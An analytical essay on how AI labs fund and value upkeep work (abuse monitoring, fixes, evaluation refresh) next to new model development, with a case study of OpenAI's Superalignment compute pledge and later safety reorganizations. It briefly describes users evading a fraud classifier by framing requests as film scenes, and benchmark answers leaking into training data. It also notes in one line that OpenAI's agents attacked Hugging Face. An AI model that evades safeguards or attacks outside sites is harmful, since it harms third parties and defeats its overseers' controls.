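# Upkeep Work and New Model Development Inside AI Labs: Funding, Staffing and Status

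## What upkeep means in an AI lab, and the criticism of innovation-centred thinking

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence models. Their main products are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer. Capability development means making a model that can do more than the last one. It uses a great deal of compute, the processing power that labs need to train, test and run their models, which comes mostly from specialized chips.

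Upkeep, or maintenance, is the work that keeps a released model, its safeguards and its tests in working order. Some users try to get forbidden output from the model, and somebody has to notice and stop them. The tests used at launch become less useful over time, and faults turn up that nobody caught before release.

Historians and sociologists of technology have argued for years that modern societies overrate invention and neglect upkeep. They mostly had ships, roads and telephone exchanges in mind, so it is unclear whether the criticism applies to AI labs. The criticism also combines two complaints, that upkeep gets too little money and that it gets too little respect, and evidence for one may not support the other.

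### The criticism

Critics of innovation-centred thinking object that it equates technology with new inventions and ignores the labour that keeps existing things working. The historian David Edgerton offered an alternative in *The Shock of the Old* (2007) by studying technology in use, meaning the things people live with, regardless of when they were invented. Much of it is old. Russell and Vinsel, in *Hail the maintainers*, cite his finding that the electric fan and many parts of the car have barely changed in a century or more. All of it needs looking after, and Ferrigato and Balbi (2025), in *Toward a media maintenance approach (MEMA)*, quote his line that "things cannot exist without maintenance".

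Edgerton also argued that maintenance rarely comes up in economic debate because economic statistics often leave it out. In *Make Maintainers*, Russell and Vinsel cite his example of Canada, where an economic survey covered maintenance for many years. It came to between 11 and 21 percent of GDP, whereas research and development accounts for about 2 percent in the OECD countries today. The figures come from different places and periods, so the comparison is rough. They suggest that maintenance is a large part of the economy, but spending a tenth or a fifth of national income on it is not clear evidence of underfunding.

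In *Hail the maintainers*, published in the online magazine Aeon in 2016, the historians of technology Andrew Russell and Lee Vinsel argued that innovation is only a small piece of what happens with technology. They grant that innovation has raised living standards, but object to "innovation-speak", the public talk that treats novelty as good in itself. They give crack cocaine as an example of a highly innovative, entrepreneurial and profitable product. Their later book, *The Innovation Delusion* (2020), describes such talk as "the rhetoric of fear", a phrase quoted in International Policy Digest's review. Declining towns try to become the next Silicon Valley, and established firms pay consultants to save them from upstarts.

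*Decoding Innovation* (Brock, 2020) summarizes a public conversation in which the two laid out the book's practical side. They distinguish preventive maintenance, done before something fails, from deferred maintenance, which an organization puts off. Years of neglect can add up to a "slow disaster". Each new system an organization adopts also adds to its "technological debt", the upkeep it will have to do later. AI labs release new models several times a year, so on this view they take on a lot of this debt.

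Steven Jackson, a scholar of information technology, goes further in *Rethinking Repair* (2014). He proposes "broken world thinking", which means treating erosion, breakdown and decay as the normal condition of technology and asking how anything keeps working. Most accounts put innovation at the top and repair somewhere "lower, later, or after" it, a ranking he attributes to a productivist bias. He thinks this ranking is factually wrong because an invention has limited effect in the world until people extend, sustain and complete it through repair. A history that stops at the invention therefore leaves out much of the reason it worked.

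### Why upkeep goes unseen

Jackson attributes the neglect of maintenance to what people notice. He draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who observed that people stop noticing a tool while it works and look at it properly only when it jams or breaks. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, whom Jackson also cites, observed the same of infrastructure. People therefore overlook maintenance when it is done well and notice it when it fails.

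*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Google researchers, describes the same pattern in AI. A company can measure its product software in clicks and views, but it has no such numbers for networks, data centres and testing tools, so colleagues take these for granted when they work and blame them when they fail. Datasets are also undervalued, including the benchmarks used to measure the field's progress. People often do careful dataset work unpaid, on top of their existing jobs, and leading conferences rarely accept papers purely about datasets. Hutchinson and colleagues drew this account from earlier studies and did not take new measurements, but they work in AI themselves.

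Star and Strauss (1999), however, hold in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People see work through indicators, such as a finished object or a changed state of affairs, and these vary with the setting. Nardi (1998), in *A Web on the Wind*, her introduction to the journal issue that carried their paper, lists the ways they think work disappears. An employer may treat the worker as a non-person, as happens to domestic servants. The worker may be in plain view while the work fades into the background, as much nursing does. Or managers may reduce both the worker and the work to a set of numbers, which is probably the most likely of these in a company managed through dashboards.

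Much of the work that goes unseen is articulation work, the unplanned coordinating and patching that makes planned work succeed. *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work* defines it as work that "gets things back on track in the face of the unexpected". Official accounts of a job usually omit it, which can lead to poor designs. Nardi describes Michael Muller's study of directory-assistance operators at US West, an American telephone company. Managers thought the job was routine, and designers planned a partly automated system around an idealized "canonical call". The design was poor because real callers arrived with muddled requests that the operators had been helping them sort out. Muller and his colleagues redesigned the system to account for this work. Customers and operators liked the new version better, and it saved time on each enquiry.

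Because upkeep gets less attention, it also gets less pay and credit. Jackson's example is an American campus, where everyone sees the professors, hardly anyone sees the night cleaners, and the professors earn more. This shows a correlation at most, since the two groups differ in much besides visibility. The economist Larry Summers was more direct about public works. Places Journal's *Maintenance and Care* reports that he told a forum "nobody ever got recognized for a maintenance project" and that hardly anyone got blamed for putting one off. Unseen work is also easy to cut. During a round of budget cuts, Apple closed its company library, which Nardi describes as one of the best industrial libraries in the world. An executive who toured it shortly before it closed remarked that the engineers should already know all this. Nardi blames invisibility only in part, and Apple would have had to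 cut something anyway.

An AI lab needs both repair and maintenance. Ferrigato and Balbi report that the sociologists Denis and Pontille distinguish repair, a visible act after a failure, from maintenance, the constant and less visible "daily pulse" that prevents failures.

### One imagined model, six months

Suppose a lab releases a model named Wren on March 1. The example is made up, and real labs divide the jobs in different ways.

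Policy enforcement, which means detecting and acting on uses of the model that its maker's rules forbid, starts the same day. Policy specialists have written the rules, which ban help with fraud, for example. Engineers run a classifier, a smaller program that scores each conversation for signs of fraud. If Wren handles 20 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is fraudulent, there are 2,000 to find. A classifier that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags half a percent of the rest will raise 1,800 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is real. Human reviewers, perhaps helped by a slower and more accurate program, check the flagged conversations. Investigators look for accounts that belong to the same gang, and somebody answers appeals from people banned by mistake. In the third week the fraudsters learn to phrase their requests as scenes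 from a film script. The engineers collect examples, retrain the classifier and check that it still allows real screenwriting, and they do this again when the fraudsters change tactics.

A post-release fix is a correction to a model or its serving system after the public has begun using it. In April a change to the software that delivers Wren's answers garbles its replies in Thai. The engineers on call reverse the change, and the trouble is over by morning. In May nurses complain that Wren refuses ordinary questions about drug doses, and this time the fault lies in the model. The lab has a few options:

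- It can add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives ahead of every conversation. That takes hours and may have side effects.
- It can put an older version back into service and lose whatever the newer one did better.
- It can train Wren further on corrected examples, which takes longer and needs compute and the attention of the researchers who trained it.

By May those researchers are working on Wren's successor. Upkeep that involves further training competes with capability development for the same people and chips, while the nightly sorting of fraud alarms mostly does not.

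Evaluation refresh means checking, correcting and replacing the tests that measure models as those tests wear out. In June a customer asks why Wren scores lower on a popular 500-question test than a rival model that seems worse at everything. An evaluation engineer goes through the questions by hand and finds that the key has the wrong answer for 30 of them, so a model that answered every question correctly would score 94 percent. The rival scores 96, so it must have matched at least ten of the wrong answers, which suggests that the key leaked into its training data. The engineer corrects the key, writes new questions, keeps some of them secret and reruns the older models so that scores remain comparable. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend that every dataset have a maintenance plan that sets out in advance how its maintainers will notice when it is out of date and fix errors. The people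 they list for such a plan include a maintainer, a funder, someone to file bugs and someone to contest the data. The funder is easy to forget, and a test that the whole field shares may have no owner with a budget.

In July, a customer-support agent notices that complaints from Brazilian teachers began on the day the fraud classifier changed, and spends an afternoon persuading two teams that they have the same problem. This is articulation work, which is in nobody's job description and won't appear in the lab's staffing figures. In August the lab releases Wren's successor, but companies that built products on Wren go on using it, so the lab now has two models to maintain.

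### Upkeep and safety research

Safety research develops new methods for making present or future models safe. It is easy to confuse with upkeep, because both aim to prevent harm and a lab may well put them in the same department, but safety research is a kind of invention. A safety researcher might spend two years on a technique for detecting deception in models more capable than any now on sale and then publish a paper, while the reviewer who reads Wren's fraud alarms has to do the same work again the next day.

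A team that invents methods for future models does not do maintenance, so a lab that closes one may still keep all of Wren's reviewers, on-call engineers and test keepers. Outsiders can learn something from the closure about how the lab's leaders weigh caution against new products. The closure may also harm upkeep later, since a classifier that guards a model today may have begun as a research project. But the link is indirect, and anyone who cites a closure as evidence about upkeep has to explain how one affects the other.

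Innovation-centred thinking also cannot fully explain cases where safety research loses out. It should favour novel, publishable, prestigious work over dull work, and safety research is novel and publishable. A preference for whatever earns revenue or wins the race to the next model would explain these cases better.

### Objections to the criticism

Writers on maintenance readily acknowledge that upkeep and invention overlap. Jackson, citing the historian Janet Abbate, says the early internet "grew by breaking". Engineers ran into the limits of existing protocols and worked around them, and some of the network's most admired features came from those workarounds. Ferrigato and Balbi quote other historians on the "innovative nature of repair". A sceptic can argue that if repair is inventive, upkeep is not a separate category that can be neglected.

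The best reply is to sort work by its purpose rather than by how clever it is. Blocking the film-script trick may take originality, but it is still upkeep, because without it a model already in use gets worse. Jackson uses the overlap to support the criticism, since it means that creativity is spread more widely than credit. I concede to the sceptic that where a lab builds a classifier for Wren and its successor together, no budget will show how much of the cost was upkeep.

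The sceptic's one valid point is that when a lab builds a single classifier for both Wren and its successor, no budget will show how much of the cost was upkeep.

Other critics object that some things should be discarded. Jackson agrees that stasis isn't automatically better than change, and adds that repair can serve terrible ends, as did the routines that kept the Nazi war machine running. Vinsel and Russell, in the conversation that Brock summarizes, also discuss when to retire a system instead of maintaining it. This question comes up constantly with tests for AI models, because a test whose answers have leaked may be impossible to fix. But retiring something also involves upkeep, because somebody has to know its condition to judge that it should be retired, and somebody has to move its users to a replacement.

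A third objection is especially strong for AI, because a new model may itself fix the old one's faults. Wren's trouble with nurses may disappear in its successor, which the lab meant to train anyway, and every researcher who goes back to patch Wren delays that successor. If the successor arrives within weeks, corrects the fault and fully replaces the old model, the objection holds, and training the successor was partly upkeep. Often, though, business customers stay on the old model, the nurses wait half a year, or the successor has new faults and needs new classifiers and tests. Public works offer a precedent for repair by replacement. According to a study quoted in Places Journal, "rehabilitation" projects funded by the World Bank and IMF tend to turn neglected maintenance into spending on new construction.

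Jean Kumagai, the magazine editor who interviewed Vinsel and Russell, pressed them on what society would give up by moving money from innovation to maintenance. They had already argued that steady investment in infrastructure can become a platform for real innovation, which is true of some infrastructure but doesn't establish how much to spend. *Innovative Maintenance, Maintaining Innovation*, a libertarian reply to the Aeon essay, argues that central planners have no evident advantage over markets in allocating resources to maintenance. Applied to AI, this argument implies that a lab with a faulty model loses customers, and so already has reason to spend what upkeep is worth. That works well for the garbled Thai but badly for fraud, because the fraudsters are the lab's customers and the victims mostly are not. A market should therefore fund upkeep more generously when faults affect paying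 users than when they affect outsiders.

### Underfunded and undervalued

Upkeep is underfunded when the staff, compute and time that a lab gives it fall short of a stated standard. Without a standard, any budget can look too small. Civil engineers judge upkeep by condition grades and maintenance backlogs. In its 2017 report card, described in Places Journal, the American Society of Civil Engineers gave American public transit a D-minus, partly because of a $90 billion backlog of maintenance projects, and found one mile of road in five in poor condition. The graders have an interest in the result, since civil engineers would get the work. Still, backlogs and condition grades are the right sort of evidence to look for.

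Signs that upkeep is under-resourced at a lab would include flagged conversations that reviewers never reach, known faults left open past the lab's own deadline, tests still in use after staff have shown them to be broken, resources that executives promised but did not deliver, and transfers of upkeep staff to a product launch. A single failure proves little, because well-funded systems also fail. A small share of the budget also proves little, because some upkeep is cheap. A failure that recurs after the people responsible asked for help and did not get it is much stronger evidence. Shortfalls can also cause further shortfalls, a cycle that management scholars call a capability trap.

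Upkeep is undervalued when the people who do it get less credit, pay or authority than people of comparable skill who build new models. The evidence would be pay and promotion in similar jobs, who is named on papers, and which teams managers cut first. Prizes are a crude but public indicator. Russell and Vinsel note that the IEEE, the electrical engineers' society, includes originality and patents among the criteria for its highest award, and that the American National Academy of Engineering typically gives its top prize to new inventions.

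Authority is harder to observe and may matter most. In *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, Wong (2025) describes a user-experience worker at a large software company, whom he calls Francine, who objected with her colleagues to helping a client after they learned it was involved in harming migrant families. A chief officer told them, in effect, to do their jobs, and the company hired an outside contractor to help the client instead. An AI lab could likewise employ plenty of reviewers and overrule them whenever a large customer breaks the rules.

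Funding and esteem do not always go together. Software maintenance is the clearest case of work that is well funded but not esteemed. It takes about 70 percent of software budgets, while new design takes about 8 percent, according to the historian Nathan Ensmenger, whom Russell and Vinsel cite. The category is loose, since programmers commonly count new features for an existing program as maintenance, but even a much smaller share would be a lot of money for work that wins so few prizes. Librarianship, by contrast, is esteemed but poorly paid. Fobazi Ettarh argues, as Places Journal reports, that librarians learn to accept low pay and growing workloads because people regard their work as a sacred calling. A chief executive's praise for safety staff is therefore weak evidence of how well they are funded or esteemed.

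The remedies differ as well. A lab that responds to a scandal by hiring two hundred reviewers has fixed its staff shortage for now, but it has done nothing for the engineer who has kept Wren's classifier running for two years while colleagues working on the successor were promoted past her. If she asks for a transfer, the lab may be short of staff again.

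## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute to the Superalignment team

The most detailed reporting on a fight over resources inside an AI lab concerns a safety research team at OpenAI. The case doesn't prove that labs neglect upkeep, because the team did no upkeep and OpenAI promised it less than most people thought.

### The pledge of July 2023

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment means getting AI systems to follow human intent. The team's job was to work out how to do that for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, which nobody had built. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years and promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.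 Leike told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that "secured" meant everything OpenAI had access to plus everything it had ordered.

Labs at the time steered their models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI expected this method to stop working for systems much smarter than people, because people can't reliably judge such systems' work. Sutskever and Leike planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human and then run it on a huge scale. During training, other AI systems would help grade its work on tasks too hard for people to grade alone. Sutskever and Leike would check the result by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. They would also deliberately train some misaligned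 models to see whether the checks caught them.

This plan needed few people and a lot of chips. Leike told the podcaster Daniel Filan (2023), in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the team had about 20 people, might have 30 by the end of the year and would probably not pass 100 in four years. The growth would come from AI workers, perhaps the equivalent of millions of people, so a shortage of chips would have hurt the plan far more than a hiring freeze. Leike said OpenAI chose 20 percent because it was large enough to show that the company was serious. A much larger share might have been unrealistic for a company that also wanted to train state-of-the-art models.

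### Twenty percent of what?

OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, to be spent over four years. Because a lab's compute grows quickly, this was a much smaller commitment than a standing fifth of everything OpenAI had, which is how many people understood it. The South China Morning Post said in its headline that the mission would "eat" a fifth of the company's compute power, and Wiblin opened his interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20 percent of its computational resources.

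As a rough illustration, if the compute OpenAI had secured is counted as 100 units, the pledge is 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if spread evenly. Suppose the company uses 100 units in the first year and triples its use every year after that, a growth rate assumed here rather than reported. The team's 5 units are then 5 percent of the company's compute in the first year, 1.7 percent in the second, 0.6 percent in the third and 0.2 percent in the fourth. If use only doubled each year, the share would still fall to 0.6 percent by the fourth year.

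The team itself did not know which version it had been promised. A source told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, that there was never a clear way of calculating the 20 percent. It could mean 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. With the same assumed growth, the readings come out like this:

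| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |

The common reading would give the team forty times as much compute as the even spread. Within weeks, one of Wiblin's listeners asked whether a fifth of the compute OpenAI had then might end up being a small amount. Leike replied that the right comparison was with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, which the pledge raised by far more than a factor of three. He was also "pretty confident" that the team would get more compute if it ran out and had a good plan. He seems to have understood the pledge as a large first instalment, in which case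 the company's handling of later requests would matter at least as much as the percentage.

### How the team asked for chips

Several kinds of work compete for a lab's limited supply of chips. A large training run can occupy many chips for months, serving customers uses chips around the clock, and research teams run their experiments on what remains. According to Kahn, OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers with new projects could ask for "flex" capacity between budgets.

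If a lab has 10,000 chips and uses 5,000 to train its next model and 3,000 to serve customers, giving one team a fifth of all the chips would use up the remaining 2,000 and leave every other research team with none. The training run also has a launch date and the customers pay, while research on a hypothetical future system has no deadline or revenue. An executive could therefore believe that research is important and still give it the lowest priority every quarter.

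About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that leadership repeatedly refused its requests for chips, even though its total compute never came close to 20 percent. Leaders also routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still did some research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model successfully controlled a stronger one. But one source said that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

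Sources disagree about when the team's shortage of chips began. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour. The staff rebelled, Altman came back, and Sutskever lost his board seat and never returned to work. Five sources said that the team's access to chips got worse after this, and sources also said that Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. One source said that the shortage had been there from the start. Office politics explains a good part of the shortfall if the five are right, but if the one source is right, OpenAI never budgeted for its promise.

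In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that the Superalignment team had received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute, according to four people who had worked on or closely with the team (the blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*). A researcher on the team said that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". If the 1 to 2 percent counts chips, the team's share of processing power was even smaller. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Farrow and Marantz also report that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. This is consistent with the account of the only source who said the shortage existed from the beginning.

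The 1 to 2 percent figure comes from people's accounts, although Tech Brew describes the New Yorker investigation as resting on hundreds of pages of undisclosed internal documents. Kahn's sources feared for their jobs or equity and stayed anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether the New Yorker's four sources were among them. People who worked on or near a team also tend to take its side. Still, the two reports agree, and Leike has complained about compute under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

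Whether 1 to 2 percent breaks the pledge depends on whether OpenAI had to spread the compute evenly over the four years. An even spread would have given the team 5 percent of the company's compute in the first year. Growth in the company's compute doesn't explain the difference, because an even spread would come out at 2 percent only if OpenAI had used two and a half times the secured stock within the year, and that stock already included chips on order. If the pledge allowed OpenAI to provide most of the compute later, however, 1 percent is on schedule, and the company has until July 2027 to spend the rest. Kahn's sources said that the team never got close to 20 percent of the secured compute, but an even spread would have delivered only about 4 percent in the roughly ten months the team lasted. The refused requests are better evidence of neglect than the percentages are.

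OpenAI could defend the refusals by saying that the team wasn't ready. Leike said in July 2023 that the team still had a lot of work to do to use the compute wisely, and that none of its methods could simply be run at scale yet. Giving 5 percent of the company's chips to 25 people with nothing large to run would have been a waste. This is a reasonable argument for starting small, but a less convincing reason to keep refusing requests from a team that was using a fraction of its allowance, unless the requests were poor, which outsiders can't judge.

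### Resignations and closure

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, saying he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence, AI as able as a person, that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike resigned within days and publicly criticized the company. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with its leadership about its core priorities for quite some time (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He thought OpenAI should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and alignment.

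OpenAI then told the remaining staff of about 25 that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman and Kahn cite a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research efforts. This was the first of several reorganizations of OpenAI's safety staff. Collin Burns, who had led the team's work on how models generalize from easy tasks to hard ones, had also left by August, according to Fortune (2024).

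Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that the company had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn describes their reply as putting much more weight on testing the models under development than on theoretical approaches to future ones. This was partly a real disagreement about method. Someone could think that superintelligence was too far off to study usefully and that OpenAI would prevent more harm by using the same chips to test its next release. But OpenAI's leaders had publicly made the opposite choice ten months earlier, and people had joined the team because of it.

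### Why nobody could enforce it

In July 2024 five senators wrote to Altman to ask what steps OpenAI would take to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research or, if it would not do so, what percentage it was actually dedicating (letter on the website of the Office of Senator Brian Schatz). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20 percent to safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). NDTV reported that on August 1 Altman posted that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent to "safety efforts across the entire company". Neither statement included a figure for how much compute OpenAI had used for safety so far.

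OpenAI had a point that the compute was not promised to the Superalignment team alone. The 2023 announcement said that the company expected many teams to contribute, and Leike told Wiblin at the time that the compute was for the problem and not necessarily for his group. But the problem was superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI had described that work as an addition to its existing work on making ChatGPT safe. Under Altman's wording, retraining a fraud classifier for ChatGPT could count towards the 20 percent, so the company could meet much of the pledge by relabelling work it was going to do anyway. The new wording brought upkeep under the pledge but did not promise it any extra compute.

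The announcement is credited to Leike and Sutskever, who were going to receive the compute, and it named no executive responsible for providing it. It did not specify whether the 20 percent would be counted in chips or hours of use, how old the chips could be, or how much was due in which year. OpenAI also set no date for publishing an account of what it had provided. If the company had instead promised the team a stated number of hours on current chips every quarter, made the vice president of research responsible for delivering them, and published the total every July, the team would have seen any shortfall by October 2023 and known whom to ask about it.

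Leike could complain to the executives who were refusing him the compute, and then he could resign. Going public was risky for other staff, because OpenAI was making those who left sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticized the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was changing the paperwork. In a letter sent after the team had closed, Kwon added that the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual.

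The promise helped OpenAI retain staff in 2023, regardless of how much of the compute it later delivered. Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool".

### The everyday work next to it

OpenAI defined the Superalignment team's job as safety research from the start. Leike told Filan in an interview that the old alignment team had two halves. One did the more ordinary work on OpenAI's best current models, and the other studied problems that did not exist yet. When ChatGPT became a big product, the first kind of work moved to other teams and grew into a project of probably more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. The second became Superalignment, with about 20 people. Leike told Wiblin that only three to five people had worked on RLHF two years earlier.

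Leike gave a commercial explanation. He told Filan that RLHF made models "a lot more commercially valuable", which made it more attractive for labs to invest in research of that kind. He also told Wiblin that RLHF, a later stage of training, took less than 2 percent of the compute used for GPT-3's initial training, and an even smaller share for GPT-4. A lab can therefore do a good deal of this everyday safety work without delaying its next model by much.

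These numbers make upkeep look better staffed than it was, because many of those hundred people were making ChatGPT a nicer product, which is closer to new development than to upkeep. Leike was also recruiting for OpenAI in both interviews, so he had reason to describe the company favourably. Even so, the Superalignment team had a novel problem, a famous cofounder and a public deadline but could not get chips, while work that improved a product already on sale grew at least twentyfold. That fits a preference for revenue better than innovation-centred thinking.

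The business case is weaker for abuse monitoring, which mostly protects people who are not customers. Leike told Wiblin in 2023 that monitoring was important work and had to continue within ChatGPT. Ten months later, he listed it among the things that needed much more of OpenAI's effort.

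## How OpenAI reorganized its safety teams from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI went on reorganizing its safety staff for more than two years after it closed the Superalignment team. It dissolved two small teams, put the rest of its safety staff under a research executive and then, according to the Financial Times, split up the team that checked its models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies splitting up that team. The two small teams mostly gave advice, and only the changes of summer 2026 affected work that OpenAI has to repeat with every release, though news reports tend to list all the changes together as one long retreat from safety.

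### AGI Readiness, October 2024

The AGI Readiness team worked on policies to help OpenAI and society prepare for artificial general intelligence. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving after more than six years. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Brundage also said OpenAI was disbanding the team and distributing its staff among other teams. Pamela Mishkin's economic research group went to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*. Brundage did not say where the others were going. OpenAI's statement wished him well but gave no reason for disbanding the team.

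Brundage's job had been shrinking for years. He had worked on methods for testing AI safety and on current questions of national and international governance, but by the end he was responsible only for how to handle a possible superhuman AGI. Meanwhile, OpenAI hired policy executives with long careers in government and politics. Meyer suggests that Brundage may have been "layered", Silicon Valley's term for a growing company putting senior hires above its early employees. If that guess is right, the closure was fairly ordinary office politics. Either way, OpenAI could ship a model and keep ChatGPT running without the team, so its closure is very weak evidence about upkeep.

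When people are moved to other teams, they keep their jobs, but their work may not continue. A colleague who had worked closely with Brundage resigned soon afterwards because she saw no place at OpenAI to continue that kind of research. Others had already resigned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune that August that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. Meyer later wrote that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left, which is a much broader claim. Kokotajlo's figure is one former employee's estimate, and it excludes the far larger group that worked on ChatGPT's behavior.

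### Mission Alignment, February 2026

OpenAI created the misleadingly named Mission Alignment team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam to promote its stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams and that Achiam would become "chief futurist". He resigned in July.

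Accounts differ on what the mission alignment team did. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes OpenAI's description of work to keep its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Data Phoenix describes a team that explained the mission to employees and the public and checked that internal operations were consistent with it. The second description fits better, because a team of seven could advise on whether OpenAI was living up to its mission but could hardly have made all of the company's systems safe. Gizmodo called it the apparent successor to Superalignment, which makes the team's closure sound like a bigger loss for safety research than it probably was.

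OpenAI called disbanding its Mission Alignment team routine and said the staff would do similar work elsewhere, but it did not specify where, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*. Staff can easily explain the mission from any department, but it is harder for them to check whether the company follows it when they work for one of the managers being checked.

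### Safety moves under research, July 2026

OpenAI made a much larger change in July 2026. The week it launched GPT-5.6, Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, told staff he was leaving. Maxwell Zeff reported in WIRED that his departure followed a reorganization. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had written to staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

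Heidecke's work covered model alignment, rule-based reward systems and evaluations for dangerous abilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Rule-based reward systems grade a model's answers against written rules during training.

Testing a new model before its launch is a borderline case of upkeep, since the model has no users yet. But as with other upkeep, the lab has to repeat the work for every model, has to replace tests that are no longer useful, and has nothing new to sell at the end. Writing each model's launch safety report is similar work. David Robinson, who resigned in October 2026, led 12 of these reports in three and a half years at OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), which averages to one every three and a half months.

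Chen gave workload as the reason for the merger. OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence", he wrote, and shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate than ever. Each extra release adds another round of testing, so his memo also implies that the recurring work was growing. The passages that Zeff quotes do not mention extra staff. Gizmodo, which mocked the turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders, conceded that nobody had direct evidence that the company was cutting safety procedures to release models faster.

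### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate owners for biological risk and cyber risk, and nobody appeared to have lost a job (report summarized in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*).

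OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team and described the change as "streamlining" before it goes public, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. The article also says Sam Altman had asked staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic in February and was staying to work on AI systems that improve themselves, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

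OpenAI then disputed the story. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety". Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, put the denial at the top of her article and admitted it should have asked for comment first. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

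Both sides agree that separate leads are now responsible for separate subjects. OpenAI said only in its denial that these leads all report to Jain, and nobody has contradicted that. The two sides disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists, but both could be right if OpenAI uses the name for specialists who work in several teams.

A team ordinarily has a head, a plan, and members who spend their time on a shared job. OpenAI's statement named no head of Preparedness, and the former head appears to have taken over one of its subjects. The Financial Times account therefore seems closer to how people work there now, although OpenAI can defend its wording. Engadget's phrase "staff cuts" is probably wrong, since the other accounts describe people moving to new posts.

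OpenAI has published staff numbers for none of the larger groups, so only Mission Alignment has a size in the table below.

| Team | Kind of work | Size | What happened to its staff | OpenAI's reason | Recurring work for every release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Advice and policy research | Not disclosed | Economists joined the chief economist; the rest joined various teams | None given | No |
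| Mission Alignment, February 2026 | Advice | 6 or 7 | Joined other teams; the leader became chief futurist | Routine change | No |
| Safety Systems, July 2026 | Safety research and recurring tests | Not disclosed | Now report to the vice president of research and safety; the head left | Faster training and releases required closer coordination | Yes |
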